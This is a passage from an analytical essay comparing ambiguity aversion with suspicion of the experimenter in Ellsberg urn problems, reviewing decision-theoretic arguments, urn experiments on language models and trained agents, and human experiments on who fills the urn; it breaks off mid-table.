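Suppose a bet pays $100 on red and $20 on black. If *e* is 0.1, the suspicious agent values the bet at 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $20 = $56. For the maxmin agent, the lowest chance of red is 0.45, so it values the bet at 0.45 × $100 + 0.55 × $20, which is also $56.

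Since the two agents give every bet the same value, they rank all bets the same way and would pay the same prices for them. Belief hedges can't distinguish them either. In the stock-index example, a suspicious agent with *e* at 0.2 would have the same matching probabilities as the agent with the small credal set, and so the same indices. An experimenter who offers more bets in the same setting will learn the size of *e* more precisely, but won't learn whether it measures distrust or the lack of a single prior.

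### What the equivalence assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent trusts the stated odds of the known urn. An agent that suspected both urns equally would also give the known bet a chance of 0.45, and would have no reason to avoid the unknown one. The assumption may fail, because someone willing to rig one urn might well lie about the other. The agent might still trust the stated odds if it has counted the balls in the known urn, or if it thinks a false statement would be easier to expose than a rigged unknown urn.

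The value of *e* must also be the same for every bet. An agent might reasonably think a cheat would go to more trouble over a $10,000 prize than a $10 one. The agent's *e* would then rise with the prize, but the maxmin rule doesn't make a credal set grow with the prize.

Finally, the agent picks one bet without randomising and hasn't seen the results of any earlier bets. If it tossed a coin to choose its colour, its chance of winning would depend on whether the cheat could see the coin. If it had seen earlier results, it could have learned how often anyone cheats.

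A further assumption is easy to miss, namely that the cheat can make any bet lose. In Ellsberg's single urn this would spoil the explanation. If there is a chance of 0.1 that a cheat will make the chosen bet lose, bets I and II both win with a chance of 0.3. The suspicious agent is indifferent between them, and also between bets III and IV. To get the common answer we have to suppose that the cheat can only change how many of the other 60 balls are black. The four bets then win with these chances:

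| Bet | Chance if nobody cheats | Worst chance a cheat can arrange | Chance when *e* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| II (black) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.300 |
| III (red or yellow) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The agent now takes I over II and IV over III. The equivalence still holds as long as we also limit the credal set to mixes with 30 red balls.

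Ellsberg's rule is a special case of this calculation. In his example, he gave the best estimate a weight of one quarter and the worst case three quarters. A suspicious agent that thinks there is a three-in-four chance that a cheat controls the black and yellow balls gives the four bets the same scores as Ellsberg did.

A suspicious agent can match the choices of any maxmin agent, whatever the shape of the maxmin agent's credal set. It does so if it is certain that an opponent will see its bet and then choose the distribution in that set that is worst for the bet. Dominiak and Duersch note that theorists already describe maxmin preferences as a game against a malevolent Nature. They add that in these theories the malevolence is a fixed feature of the decision maker's preferences, whereas a real opponent's malevolence depends on what he stands to gain.

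### Can suspicion explain anything?

An explanation that can reproduce the choices of every maxmin agent may be too flexible to be useful. Its flexibility is easier to see if each state of the world specifies the colour that would come up after each possible bet. The suspicious agent with *e* at 0.1 then has an ordinary sharp prior over four states.

| State | Bet on red | Bet on black | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
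| Red comes up whatever the bet | Wins | Loses | 0.45 |
| Black comes up whatever the bet | Loses | Wins | 0.45 |
| The colour that the agent bet on comes up | Wins | Wins | 0 |
| The other colour comes up | Loses | Loses | 0.10 |

Nothing here violates Savage's axioms. But we can produce any pair of matching probabilities for red and black by changing the numbers in the last column. So if we accept these states and put no limit on the prior, expected utility is consistent with every possible result of the colour swap.

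Philosophers have debated a similar move, called redefinition. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, criticise the philosopher Richard Bradley for using it on Ellsberg's urn. Bradley adds the chance of winning to the description of each outcome, so that $100 won at a chance of one third is a different outcome from $100 won at two thirds. The sure-thing principle applies only when two bets share an outcome. After the change, Ellsberg's bets no longer share the outcomes the principle requires, so no choice among them can violate it. Mongin and Baccelli call such a rescue logically trivial. It removes the contradiction without giving any reason to expect the choices people make. They also think Bradley chose an unnatural description. If we attach to each outcome the chance of drawing that colour, rather than the chance of winning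 the bet, the shared outcomes return and the common answer violates the principle again.

Mongin and Baccelli's charge of logical triviality, which they made in another context, doesn't apply to suspicion of the experimenter. With *e* at 0.1, the agent must prefer the known urn on both colours, so the model does predict the choices. Mongin and Baccelli also mention a worry from this literature that almost any consideration could be included in a redescribed outcome, and this does apply. If we may choose a new pattern of distrust for every agent and every bet, the model doesn't rule out any choices.

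Suspicion is a belief about people, so it should change when facts about them change. *e* should fall if somebody seals the urn before the agent picks a colour, or if the filler earns nothing when the agent loses. If the filler is paid when the agent wins, the agent might even prefer the unknown urn. Dominiak and Duersch point out that theories of ambiguity aversion predict no change when only the filler's payment changes, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. Morris thought it would be interesting to see how much the Ellsberg choices change when the experimenter's incentives are emphasized.

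Morris also proposes a test that doesn't require changing the incentives. He would count it as compelling evidence of true ambiguity aversion if hidden information could explain each of an agent's choices on its own, but only by assuming that the people around it had different information each time. A clear case would be an agent that avoids red because the experimenter must know that red is scarce, then avoids black in the same sealed urn because the experimenter must know that black is scarce.

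Both sides can explain results of these tests that seem to count against them. A defender of credal sets can say that learning who filled the urn is information about the mix, so the set may reasonably shrink or move. A defender of suspicion can say that the agent didn't believe the seal. The rule of thumb that Morris describes makes the tests even harder to interpret. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, also argue that people make the Ellsberg choices out of habits that serve them well where an opponent can manipulate the odds. They regard the choices as rational in those settings but mistaken in a laboratory where nobody can manipulate anything. A person who acts on such a habit might go on avoiding the unknown urn after every safeguard, just as a person with a credal set would. So a change in the agent's choices after safeguards is good evidence that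 it was suspicious, but the absence of a change is weaker evidence that it was not.

### What defenders of credal sets can answer

Kadane's argument shows that a person who suspects the experimenter can make the Ellsberg choices without violating expected utility, but not that the people who make them are suspicious. Ellsberg thought the choices could remain reasonable even when the person offering the bets knew no more than the subject. A suspicious agent can reproduce Ellsberg's scores exactly, so his disagreement with Kadane is over his remark that people who follow his rule don't actually expect the worst. Ellsberg's agent may prefer to bet on red even if it thinks black is as likely to win, whereas Kadane's agent prefers red because it thinks black is less likely to win.

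The defenders can also ask where *e* comes from. If, as Gilboa and Schmeidler hold, the subject knows too little about the urn to form one prior, he probably knows even less about the experimenter's motives, so it would be strange if he had a precise probability that the experimenter cheats. Levi held that inquirers should keep disputed points in suspense until inquiry resolves them, and whether the experimenter cheats is surely such a point. Levi wrote before Kadane, but his principle extends easily to this case. An agent that leaves *e* open between 0 and 0.2 is suspicious and also has a credal set. Its chance of winning on red lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and under the maxmin rule it will act on 0.4.

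Morris quotes a different kind of objection from the economist Truman Bewley. People may refuse to bet against each other because each suspects the other has secretly learned more, but Bewley found this explanation hard to reconcile with people's usual fondness for their own decisions. The objection seems stronger for bets between equals than for an urn the experimenter has filled.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue against ambiguity aversion with an example in which the agent chooses in stages. Suppose Ellsberg's subject can first pay a small fee, which adds a $100 prize if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on red or black. If she paid the fee, her plan amounts to a choice between bets III and IV, and she prefers IV, so she should bet on black. If she didn't pay, her plan is a choice between I and II, and she prefers I, so she should bet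 on red. By the time she bets, the fee is spent and she knows the ball isn't yellow, yet if she is averse to ambiguity and sticks to her plan, the colour she bets on must depend on whether she paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would call this irrational.

A suspicious subject could make the same choices with better justification. If she thinks the filler learns her plan and stocks the urn against it, then paying the fee changes what the urn is likely to hold, so she has a reason to take the payment into account. This justification fails if someone sealed the urn before she decided whether to pay.

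## What have unknown-urn experiments on AI systems found?

Most language models that researchers have tested choose the known urn over the unknown one, and some do so almost every time. Researchers at DeepMind have also trained small agents to avoid risky or unfamiliar options, and we know why those agents do so because the researchers designed the training that caused it. For language models we have only their choices, from experiments that mostly tested whether models avoid the unknown urn rather than why they do.

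### Bets on red alone

*Sparks of Rationality* tested Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and two sizes of Qwen3 on an urn task. A typical prompt described a "known urn" with 25 red and 25 black balls and an "unknown urn" with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn won $30, and drawing a black ball won nothing. The model had to reply with the text of one option. The study varied the prize and the wording, and shuffled the order of the two options.

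Most of the models took the known urn in nearly every trial, far more often than people typically do. When Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its choices between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds followed expected value closely. It treated stated probabilities almost at face value and showed almost no risk aversion. It still took the known urn when reasoning this way, so a general failure to understand bets does not explain the preference.

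Red pays in both urns, and the paper describes no version in which black pays. All four readings therefore remain possible, as does the possibility that the model had no preference and had to pick something.

In their task on gambles with stated odds, the same researchers left out a probability of 0.50 to limit the effect of an obvious focal number. But the known option in the urn prompt is labeled "50/50", so a model that favors that number would choose the known urn regardless of how it judged the unknown one.

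### Bets on both colours

*Behavioral Economics of AI* takes its ambiguity question from Ellsberg's two-urn task and includes the colour swap. The researchers collected 100 responses from each of twelve OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models released between 2022 and 2024. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.5.

The study classed a response as "rational" if it fits expected utility, "human-like" if it departs from expected utility in the way most people do, and "other" if it does neither. The flagship model of each company (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) gave only rational or human-like responses to the ambiguity question. Choosing the unknown urn for both colours would presumably count as "other", so none of the four behaved like Ellsberg's small minority.

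Claude 3 Opus's responses to the ambiguity question must have been mostly human-like. It did not give mostly rational responses to any of the six questions about preferences, and it gave "other" responses to only two, neither of them the ambiguity question.

A colour swap rules out a fixed pessimistic prior only if the model treats both bets as being about the same urn. For questions with two scenarios, the study generally puts both in one prompt and tells the model to treat each as "completely separate from the other". That is harmless in a question about gains and losses, for example. But if the Ellsberg question follows the same pattern, the instruction could lead the model to imagine two unknown urns, and a fixed pessimistic prior about each would again explain its choices.

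The study's classes also presuppose a reason for avoiding the unknown urn. The study treats ambiguity aversion as one of six biases in preferences, and uses ten other questions to test for biases in beliefs. But a model that avoids the urn because it suspects somebody stacked it is acting on a belief. The study would class its choices as irrational even if that belief were consistent and the choices maximised expected utility given it.

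An earlier study, *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, compared GPT-4's behaviour on the Ellsberg and Allais paradoxes. In the Allais paradox every probability is stated, but people's choices still conflict with expected utility, often because they give extra weight to a sure gain. GPT-4 avoided this conflict in two versions of the Allais problem but not in the Ellsberg problem. As with Qwen3, the conflict arose only where probabilities were missing.

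GPT-4 also passed the Ellsberg test once the researchers gave it high-level principles of rational choice, whereas some of Ellsberg's respondents kept their answers after he had shown them the conflict. A model can follow an instruction to be consistent by changing its answer, whatever produced the original, so the change doesn't show that GPT-4 had no real aversion to ambiguity and merely made a mistake. If told to obey expected utility, a maxmin agent and an agent acting from habit would both have to change how they choose, and their choices afterwards would look the same.

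Instructions do not always work so well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational responses on the preference questions by only about four percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve responses further on three questions about risk.

### Ties, hypothetical money and the order of the options

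A model that is indifferent between the urns but always picks the known one will look extremely averse to ambiguity. *Sparks of Rationality* offered "Indifferent" as an answer in its tests of whether models have consistent preferences, but not in its example urn prompt.

Adding an "indifferent" answer might not solve the problem. In one published trace, Qwen3-4B could choose $20, choose $30, or say that it was indifferent. Its written reasoning noted that an AI cannot receive money and settled on "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. So a model may call itself indifferent because the prize means nothing to it, not because it rates the options equally, and its reasoning may not match its choice. Making the known urn slightly less likely to win, as Kuzmics and his co-authors did with people, is a safer way to break ties because the experimenter doesn't have to interpret the word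 "indifferent".

The use of hypothetical money seems to matter less when the odds are stated, since Qwen3 chose between imaginary sums much as an agent trying to get as many dollars as possible would. It matters more for suspicion. In the urn prompt, nobody fills the urn, nobody pays the $30, and nobody gains when the model loses. A person in a laboratory can suspect the researcher, but it is hard to say whom the model would suspect. I count this as weak evidence against a belief in cheating, but not against the milder possibility that a model has learned from text to expect whichever colour wins the prize to be unlikely.

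Shuffling the order of the options stops a position effect from looking like ambiguity aversion, but it can make a model that ignores the question look like a model with no preference. One version of Olmo 3, trained to follow instructions without reasoning first, at first seemed neutral about ambiguity. On closer inspection, it was largely following the order in which the two urns appeared. Because the researchers had shuffled that order, the model chose each urn about equally often.

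Reporting the shares separately for each order would show how much a model's choice depends on position. Suppose a model takes the known urn in 75 per cent of trials overall. If the share is the same under both orders, that suggests a moderate preference for the known urn. If the model takes the known urn every time it comes first and half the time when it comes second, position accounts for much of the result. *Sparks of Rationality* did check for order effects in its separate test of whether models have complete preferences, which asked each question in both orders and counted a changed answer as a failure.

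The effect of labels is harder to remove by shuffling. The prompt names the urns "known" and "unknown", and "unknown" has unfavourable associations unrelated to the balls. An experimenter could instead call them urn A and urn B, and put numbers in both descriptions, for instance by saying that urn B holds between 0 and 50 red balls. A model that simply picks the option with numbers would then no longer have an obvious choice.

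### What a near-certain choice says about strength

The share of trials in which a model takes the known urn depends on how much better it rates that urn and on how reliably it acts on small differences. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a way to measure reliability on its own. He assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities and utilities, and adds a number α for its sensitivity to differences in expected utility. If two bets have expected utilities *A* and *B*, the agent chooses the first with probability

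1 / (1 + exp(−α · (*A* − *B*))),

where exp is the exponential function. An agent with α at zero chooses at random. As α grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the better bet.

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) applies this to GPT-4o, using 30 gambles on urns of 60 to 120 balls with prizes from $0 to $3. Eight gambles gave the number of balls of every colour, twelve gave only upper or lower limits for some colours, and ten gave the count for just one colour. GPT-4o first wrote an assessment of each gamble, then chose among two to four gambles at a time. Each of 100 problems appeared three times in different orders because pilot work had suggested a possible position bias. GPT-4o therefore made 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

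The table gives the estimates of α. Its last column applies the formula to a case where the known urn is worth 0.03 more than the unknown one, with winning worth 1 and losing worth 0. An agent would have this gap if it gave the unknown urn a 0.47 chance of winning and the known urn a 0.50 chance.

| Temperature | Median α | 90% interval | Share choosing the known urn if it is worth 0.03 more |
|---|---|---|---|
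| 0.0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 83% |

An agent this sensitive would choose the known urn in nearly every trial even if it preferred that urn only very slightly. The estimates are for GPT-4o, and the small models in *Sparks of Rationality* may be less sensitive. Still, their near-unanimous choices don't show that they dislike ambiguity more than people do. They may dislike it less but act on that preference more consistently. To find out, an experiment would have to measure their matching probability by varying the number of red balls in the known urn.

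The table also shows that changing the temperature alone can move the share by more than ten points. Raising the temperature made GPT-4o less sensitive both on the urns and on a task about insurance claims, but Helzner did not claim such an effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on either task.

Noise could also explain a result in *Sparks of Rationality*. Sadness tends to reduce ambiguity aversion in people, so the researchers tried to induce something like it in the models. Qwen3-4B's share of known-urn choices rose modestly when the prompt told it to act sad, but fell when the researchers instead added a sadness-related vector to its internal activations, most clearly at higher stakes. They interpret the fall as a human-like move towards neutrality. But a share near 100 per cent has little room to rise, and more erratic choices would move it towards 50. In their other tests, both methods made choices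 less consistent, and stronger steering did so more.

### What a fitted prior can't reveal

Helzner's method fits probabilities as well as α, but his simulations show that it can't recover GPT-4o's prior from a realistic number of choices, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to nearly the same choices. For example, a 0.5 chance of a prize with utility 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.2, and so does a 0.4 chance of a prize with utility 0.5. In the simulations, the method estimated α precisely but left the beliefs and utilities uncertain.

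Helzner added choices with stated odds, which reveal utilities without involving the agent's beliefs, and proved that they determine the utilities in principle. When he kept the total number of choices the same, however, they reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 per cent. Matching probabilities don't depend on the utilities, so they avoid this problem.

Even a precise estimate of the probabilities wouldn't show that GPT-4o has a single prior. The fitted model derives the chances of the four prizes from GPT-4o's written assessment of each gamble. It doesn't require the chance of red in one gamble and the chance of black in another to add up to 1, even if both gambles describe the same urn. Suppose a maxmin agent values bets on red and on black as if each had a 0.4 chance of winning. The fitted model can assign each bet that chance, and the agent would then appear to be an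 excellent maximiser of expected utility. The same could happen with a suspicious agent, or with one that has a mild bias towards stated odds.

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* reports checks in which the model fitted GPT-4o's choices adequately at every temperature. For the reason just given, this is not evidence against a credal set. Helzner places any test for ambiguity aversion outside the scope of his work because his model has the wrong form for it. He thinks somebody could build a version around the maxmin rule, although the rule's switches between worst cases would make it harder to fit. The framework could not express Levi's theory, which allows two options to be incomparable and so doesn't give each option a single value.

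### Recalling the paradox

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles, and language models learn from such text. A model may therefore give the usual answer to the puzzle without weighing the bets. This is a concern for *Behavioral Economics of AI* because the researchers deliberately kept their prompts close to the original questions.

It is less obvious what a model would recall, because the literature reports that most people take the known urn both times and also explains that this violates expected utility. A model could pick up either the popular choice or the consistent one. Textbooks give a correct answer to questions about beliefs, such as those that test for the gambler's fallacy, and warn against the common mistake, but on questions about preferences they tend to report what people choose.

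Recall could then help to explain the main pattern in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Compared with older models, newer ones were 41 percentage points more likely to give rational responses on beliefs and 27 points more likely to give human-like responses on preferences. Each figure pools several questions, so neither shows that newer models avoid the unknown urn more often. The researchers conjecture that the change on preferences comes partly from training on human feedback, which teaches models to produce responses that people like. But newer models are also trained on much more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion.

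GPT-4's results on the two paradoxes don't fit simple recall so well. Both paradoxes are famous, and the literature on each describes a popular answer that conflicts with expected utility. If GPT-4 had been repeating the popular answer, it should have failed both tests, and if it had been repeating the point that this answer conflicts with expected utility, it should have passed both. But it may have remembered the two puzzles differently.

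Recall resembles the known-urn habit, but they predict different choices when the puzzle changes. A model with the habit should choose stated odds in any setting, including bets about shipments or medical trials, while a model that recalls the puzzle should lose its preference when the question no longer looks like Ellsberg's. *Sparks of Rationality* varied the prize and the wording but kept the two urns, so its results can't distinguish recall from habit. The gambles in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* would be much harder to recognise because they have unusual numbers of balls and four prizes, but the paper didn't test for avoidance.

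A simple test keeps the familiar wording but makes the familiar answer a bad one. If the known urn held 5 red balls out of 50, a model that still chose it would almost certainly be following a habit or repeating a remembered answer. A switch to the unknown urn would rule out a strict habit and blind repetition, but not a weaker preference for stated odds. It would also be little help in telling a credal set from a suspicious prior, since an agent with either might switch.

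### An environment that works against the agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with a known cause and looking at the behaviour it produced. A standard result is that agents with a memory that train on many related tasks learn to act as if they held a sharp prior over the tasks and maximised expected reward. They should therefore be neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. To change this, the researchers altered the experience the agents learned from.

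In the urn tasks, a green marble gave a reward of +1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. One method was designed to produce sensitivity to risk.

1. The agent chose an urn.
2. The environment drew several candidate marbles from that urn's true contents.
3. The environment looked up how much the agent itself currently valued each candidate.
4. It picked one candidate at random, with a weight of exp(β · value), and gave the agent the reward for that marble.

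When β is negative, the agent tends to receive whichever marble it values least. Suppose an urn holds five green and five red marbles, β is −0.2, and there are many candidates. If green pays +1, the chance of green falls from 0.5 to about 0.40. If the rewards are swapped so that red pays +1, the chance of red falls to about 0.40 instead. The researchers prove that an agent in such an environment values an urn at approximately its average reward plus β times the variance of the reward, so a negative β makes it averse to risk.

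The training produced this behaviour. The researchers let the agents choose between an urn of white marbles and a mixed urn with visible contents, and tested every possible mix of ten marbles. With β at −1, the agents mostly chose the safe white urn. Higher values of β made them choose the mixed urn more often, especially when its rewards varied widely.

This closely models suspicion of a cheat who interferes after the bet. The agent needs no credal set. It has learned that the draw tends to go against its wishes, which is true during training. But this distrust applies to urns whose contents are in full view. As with a person who suspects both urns equally, it gives the agent no reason to prefer a known urn to an unknown one.

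The distrust may even lead the agent to choose the unknown urn. The environment can only pick among marbles that the urn contains, so it has the most effect on a mixed urn and none on an urn of a single colour. Suppose the unknown urn is either all green or all red, with equal probability. The chance of drawing green is then 0.5, compared with 0.40 for the known five-and-five urn. If all eleven mixes of red and green are equally likely, the chance for the unknown urn is about 0.44, still higher than for the known one. To get the Ellsberg pattern from this method, the researchers would have to tilt only the draws from urns that the agent can't inspect.

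In another version, the agents could not see the contents of either urn and learned about them over 20 draws. One urn always held marbles of a single colour. When β was zero or negative, the agents always began with that urn. The researchers point out that this was a smart way to start, because a single marble revealed everything about that urn. A preference for the more predictable urn can therefore come from seeking information rather than from caution, at least when more draws remain.

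### Agents that learn from disagreement

For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a committee of 20 agents, each trained separately on urns of white, red and green marbles. The agents learned nearly the same values for such urns, but their estimates differed when an urn contained a colour that none of them had seen.

The researchers then trained another agent to make the final choice. For each urn, it received the average and spread of the committee's estimates but not the urn's contents, so that it could notice an unfamiliar urn without learning to recognise particular colours. Its training urns included blue marbles, which the committee had never seen. Each blue marble reduced the agent's payoff by 1 in one condition and increased it by 1 in the other.

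For the test, the researchers replaced blue with yellow, which was new to both the committee and the final agent. The committee's estimates spread further apart as the number of yellow marbles increased. The final agent avoided urns with yellow marbles if blue had been penalized, and sought them out if blue had been rewarded. The researchers designed a similar test in a grid world, where the agent collected marbles in a room and came across a new grey kind.

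The committee resembles a credal set, and the researchers describe it that way. It holds several estimates, the final agent does not single out any of them, and they agree where experience is plentiful. However, the final agent uses the estimates differently from a maxmin agent, which would value the urn by its lowest estimate whatever blue marbles had paid. The final agent learned from rewards what to do when the estimates differed, and the same spread of estimates led it to avoid the urn in one condition and favor it in the other.

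By the final agent's estimate, avoiding yellow marbles had the higher expected reward, because disagreement had come before losses in its experience. One could therefore describe the agent as having a fixed pessimistic prior about unfamiliar colours, with no need for a credal set.

A version of the colour swap could separate these descriptions. Here the committee can see the urn's contents, so what the agent doesn't know is the value of a yellow marble. The experimenter could add a bet that pays the opposite of whatever yellow pays. An agent that firmly expected yellow to pay −1 should take that bet, while a maxmin agent with estimates on both sides of zero should refuse both bets. An agent that had learned only to avoid disagreement would also refuse both, because the committee should disagree just as much about the opposite bet. The urns that Grau-Moya and colleagues list for their tests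 include no such bet.

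## Does it matter who fills the urn?

Who fills the urn matters in some experiments with people and makes no measurable difference in others. To test this, the experimenter describes the unknown urn in the same words every time and varies only what the filler earns when the bettor wins, what the filler or the person offering the bet knows about the mix, or whether the filler has an opportunity to act after learning which colour pays.

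A suspicious agent with a matching probability of 0.4 should raise it to 0.5 once it learns that whoever fills the urn has no reason to make its bet lose. A maxmin agent that formed its credal set only from the stated contents should choose as before, and so should an agent with a habit of choosing the known urn.

### Fillers who win or lose with the bettor

Dominiak and Duersch varied the filler's motive, using a 30-ball version of Ellsberg's single urn. In two of their three treatments, students filled the urns for other students. Each filler received an urn containing ten red balls and added 20 more, chosen freely from 20 black and 20 yellow balls. His partner, the decider, then made Ellsberg's two choices and could win €4 on each.

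In the aligned treatment, the filler earned whatever the decider won. In the opposed treatment, the filler started with €12 and lost whatever the decider won. In the standard treatment, the experimenters filled a single urn themselves and did not say how. All deciders had the same information about the contents.

Game theory predicts different choices for aligned and opposed fillers. The opposed treatment is the zero-sum game described earlier, where taking bets I and IV is an equilibrium choice and the filler adds ten balls of each colour. If the decider instead puts both bets on black (II and IV), an aligned filler will want to add 20 black balls. This is an equilibrium, and so is the same arrangement with yellow. Coordinating on a colour earns the decider €5.33 on average, while the common pair of bets, I and IV, earns €4.

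| Treatment | Filler | Deciders | Share taking bets I and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Student who earns what the decider wins | 31 | 22.6% |
| Opposed | Student who loses what the decider wins | 33 | 48.5% |
| Standard | Experimenter | 40 | 57.5% |

The aligned treatment differed significantly from the other two (p = 0.039 and p = 0.004), but the opposed and standard treatments did not differ significantly (p = 0.486). Deciders with an aligned filler mostly bet on a single colour, and their scores on an optimism questionnaire had no significant effect on their choices. The aligned fillers also tried to coordinate, and were more likely than the opposed ones to add only black balls or none. But fillers and deciders had no way to agree on a colour, so they gained very little.

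The opposed and standard treatments gave similar results, and Dominiak and Duersch infer from this that people in ordinary Ellsberg experiments see the experimenter as an opponent. But the groups are too small to show that the treatments were equivalent. By a rough calculation, the true share in the standard treatment could be from 14 percentage points below the opposed share to 32 above it.

The lack of a neutral filler is a bigger problem. An aligned filler removes a threat, but also gives the decider a reason to bet on a colour, since the filler may have picked the same one. A student paid a flat fee to fill the urn would have removed the threat without giving the decider that reason. Without that treatment, we can't tell how much of the fall from 57.5 to 22.6 per cent comes from the loss of suspicion.

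Some people probably ignored the filler. In the opposed treatment, 45.5 per cent of deciders bet on one colour throughout, which a hostile filler could have exploited. Dominiak and Duersch think it unlikely that so many were playing a sophisticated mixed strategy. They say these deciders' bets don't support theories of ambiguity aversion either, because somebody who always bets on one colour behaves as if she has a single prior.

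### Can a credal set change with the filler?

A defender of credal sets may reply that people's attitudes depend on the setting. In one version of this reply, people look at the worst distribution in their set when the filler is hostile and at the best one when he is friendly. Dominiak and Duersch derive two predictions from this version, both of which failed. Nobody should take bets I and IV with a friendly filler, and the number of people betting on a single colour should be the same with either filler, since someone with only one distribution has no worst or best to switch between.

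In a looser version, the credal set itself changes. Dominiak and Duersch object that a theory whose parameters can change with every situation has no predictive power. The objection is fair if the theory doesn't specify where the set comes from, but a defender could say that the set follows from what the agent knows about the filler.

That doesn't obviously help here. A friendly filler who wants to coordinate is likely to add only black or only yellow balls, and the decider doesn't know which. Her lowest chance of black is then close to zero, so she should like bets I and IV more than before. To explain the actual result, the defender must assume that the decider expects the filler to guess her colour.

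In *Interactive Ellsberg tasks*, the journal version of the study, Dominiak and Duersch (2019) conclude that at least a quarter of subjects see the situation as interactive and that the others behave as ambiguity models predict. This milder conclusion seems a better reading of the evidence than the working paper's claim that people in Ellsberg experiments are better described as playing a game against the filler.

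### An urn that the other participants fill

Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, removed the experimenter's superior knowledge of the mix by letting participants determine each other's odds. His first experiment had 418 participants in 16 sessions in Zurich. Each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, and could then bet on which symbol most of the others had sent, or on heads or tails of a fair coin. A correct bet paid €4.

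The participants stated how much they valued each bet and received the one they valued most. In 14 of the 16 sessions, they preferred the symbols to the coin. Their statements had little effect on what they earned, so Chen ran a second experiment in which participants chose a bet and earned money if it won. Each participant had a virtual urn containing one ball for every other participant, marked with the symbol that person had sent. A random draw from the urn decided the bet. Participants again leaned towards the symbols. Chen concludes that few people, if any, are averse to ambiguity to an economically meaningful extent.

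But the symbols may also have offered better odds than the coin. In the first experiment, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, perhaps because they expected others to think alike. Suppose a participant in a session of 28 sends a heart, and thinks each of the other 27 has a 0.55 chance of having done the same. The chance that most of them sent hearts is about 0.70, because a small lean in each person's choice has a larger effect on the majority. A maxmin agent that considered every individual chance from 0.52 to 0.58 possible would still give hearts at least a 0.58 chance of winning, so it would prefer them to the coin.

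The second experiment used a single draw, so a 0.55 chance stayed at 0.55, which was still better than the coin's odds. Participants who thought their symbol was more common were more likely to bet on the urn. Chen warns that he asked for these beliefs after the bet and didn't pay for accuracy, so people may have adjusted them to fit their choice. He accepts that participants may have been slightly averse to ambiguity, but that what they saw as better odds outweighed this.

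### Removing the opponent without adding a friend

Psychologists tested for suspicion long before these experiments. Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations in five experiments. One was the "hostile nature" hypothesis, that people expect an ambiguous option to be biased against them. They found no effect of this expectation on choices. Of the six explanations, only the expectation of being evaluated by others had an effect. It led people to choose the less ambiguous option, apparently because that option was easier to justify.

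Curley and colleagues' result may not be final. PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022) records the approval of Yiu and Feldman's plan to repeat the key studies with a large online sample and add measures of hostility bias and anticipated regret. PCI RR reviews such plans before researchers collect their data.

Oechssler and Roomets tried to fill an urn without anyone choosing its contents. At the start of their sessions, students hammered nails into a board without knowing why. The experimenters then made the board the back of a box, and a student was to drop 21 rubber balls in at the top. The balls would bounce off the nails into black and white bags, and the count in each would set the numbers of blue and yellow marbles in the urn. Because the nails were new and irregularly placed, not even the experimenters knew what mix to expect.

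Nine of the urn's 30 marbles were green. Each student made one choice, between green and one of the other two colours, before anyone dropped the balls. Someone who thought blue and yellow equally likely would give each a 0.35 chance and green 0.30, so choosing green would lower her chance of winning. Of the 121 students who saw the machine, 45.5 per cent chose green, compared with 37.7 per cent of a control group of 53 who never saw it and learned only that the mix was unknown. The difference was not significant (p = 0.58), and suspicion predicts the opposite, with more green choices in the control group.

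A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the machine runs from 8 points less avoidance to 24 points more, so suspicion that the machine could remove probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the avoidance in the control group. The students also said whether they thought the experimenters could have manipulated the mix, and their answers did not predict their choices. Of the 20 students who chose green in the control group, 15 said they did so because it was safer.

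Chen criticizes the design because the instructions told students that the machine was meant to make the bag unpredictable, which may have prompted some of them to avoid the bag. If so, the instructions could have hidden a fall in suspicion.

### Four ways to fill an urn

The most direct comparison of methods comes from Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*. They first surveyed 69 studies from the previous decade. In 55 of these, the experimenter set the mix for at least some of the bets without telling subjects how. Researchers in the other 14 took more trouble to avoid suspicion. In one study, an author's four-year-old son filled the urn, on the theory that small children are less strategic than adults.

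Li and colleagues then assigned 233 students to four groups. For the first, an experimenter filled the urns. For the second, two randomly chosen participants filled them before hearing anything about the tasks, then took their show-up fee and left. For the third, the mix of colours depended on numbers a participant drew from envelopes, and for the fourth, on the decimals of temperatures in distant cities. All students chose their own winning colour before the tasks and could inspect the urns at the end.

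The experimenters measured matching probabilities for events with a natural chance of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They fitted a line to the three answers and calculated the indices *b* and *a* from it. Zero again means that the person behaves as if she has a single prior.

| How the mix was set | Average matching probability for a natural chance of 0.5 | *b* (aversion) | *a* (insensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
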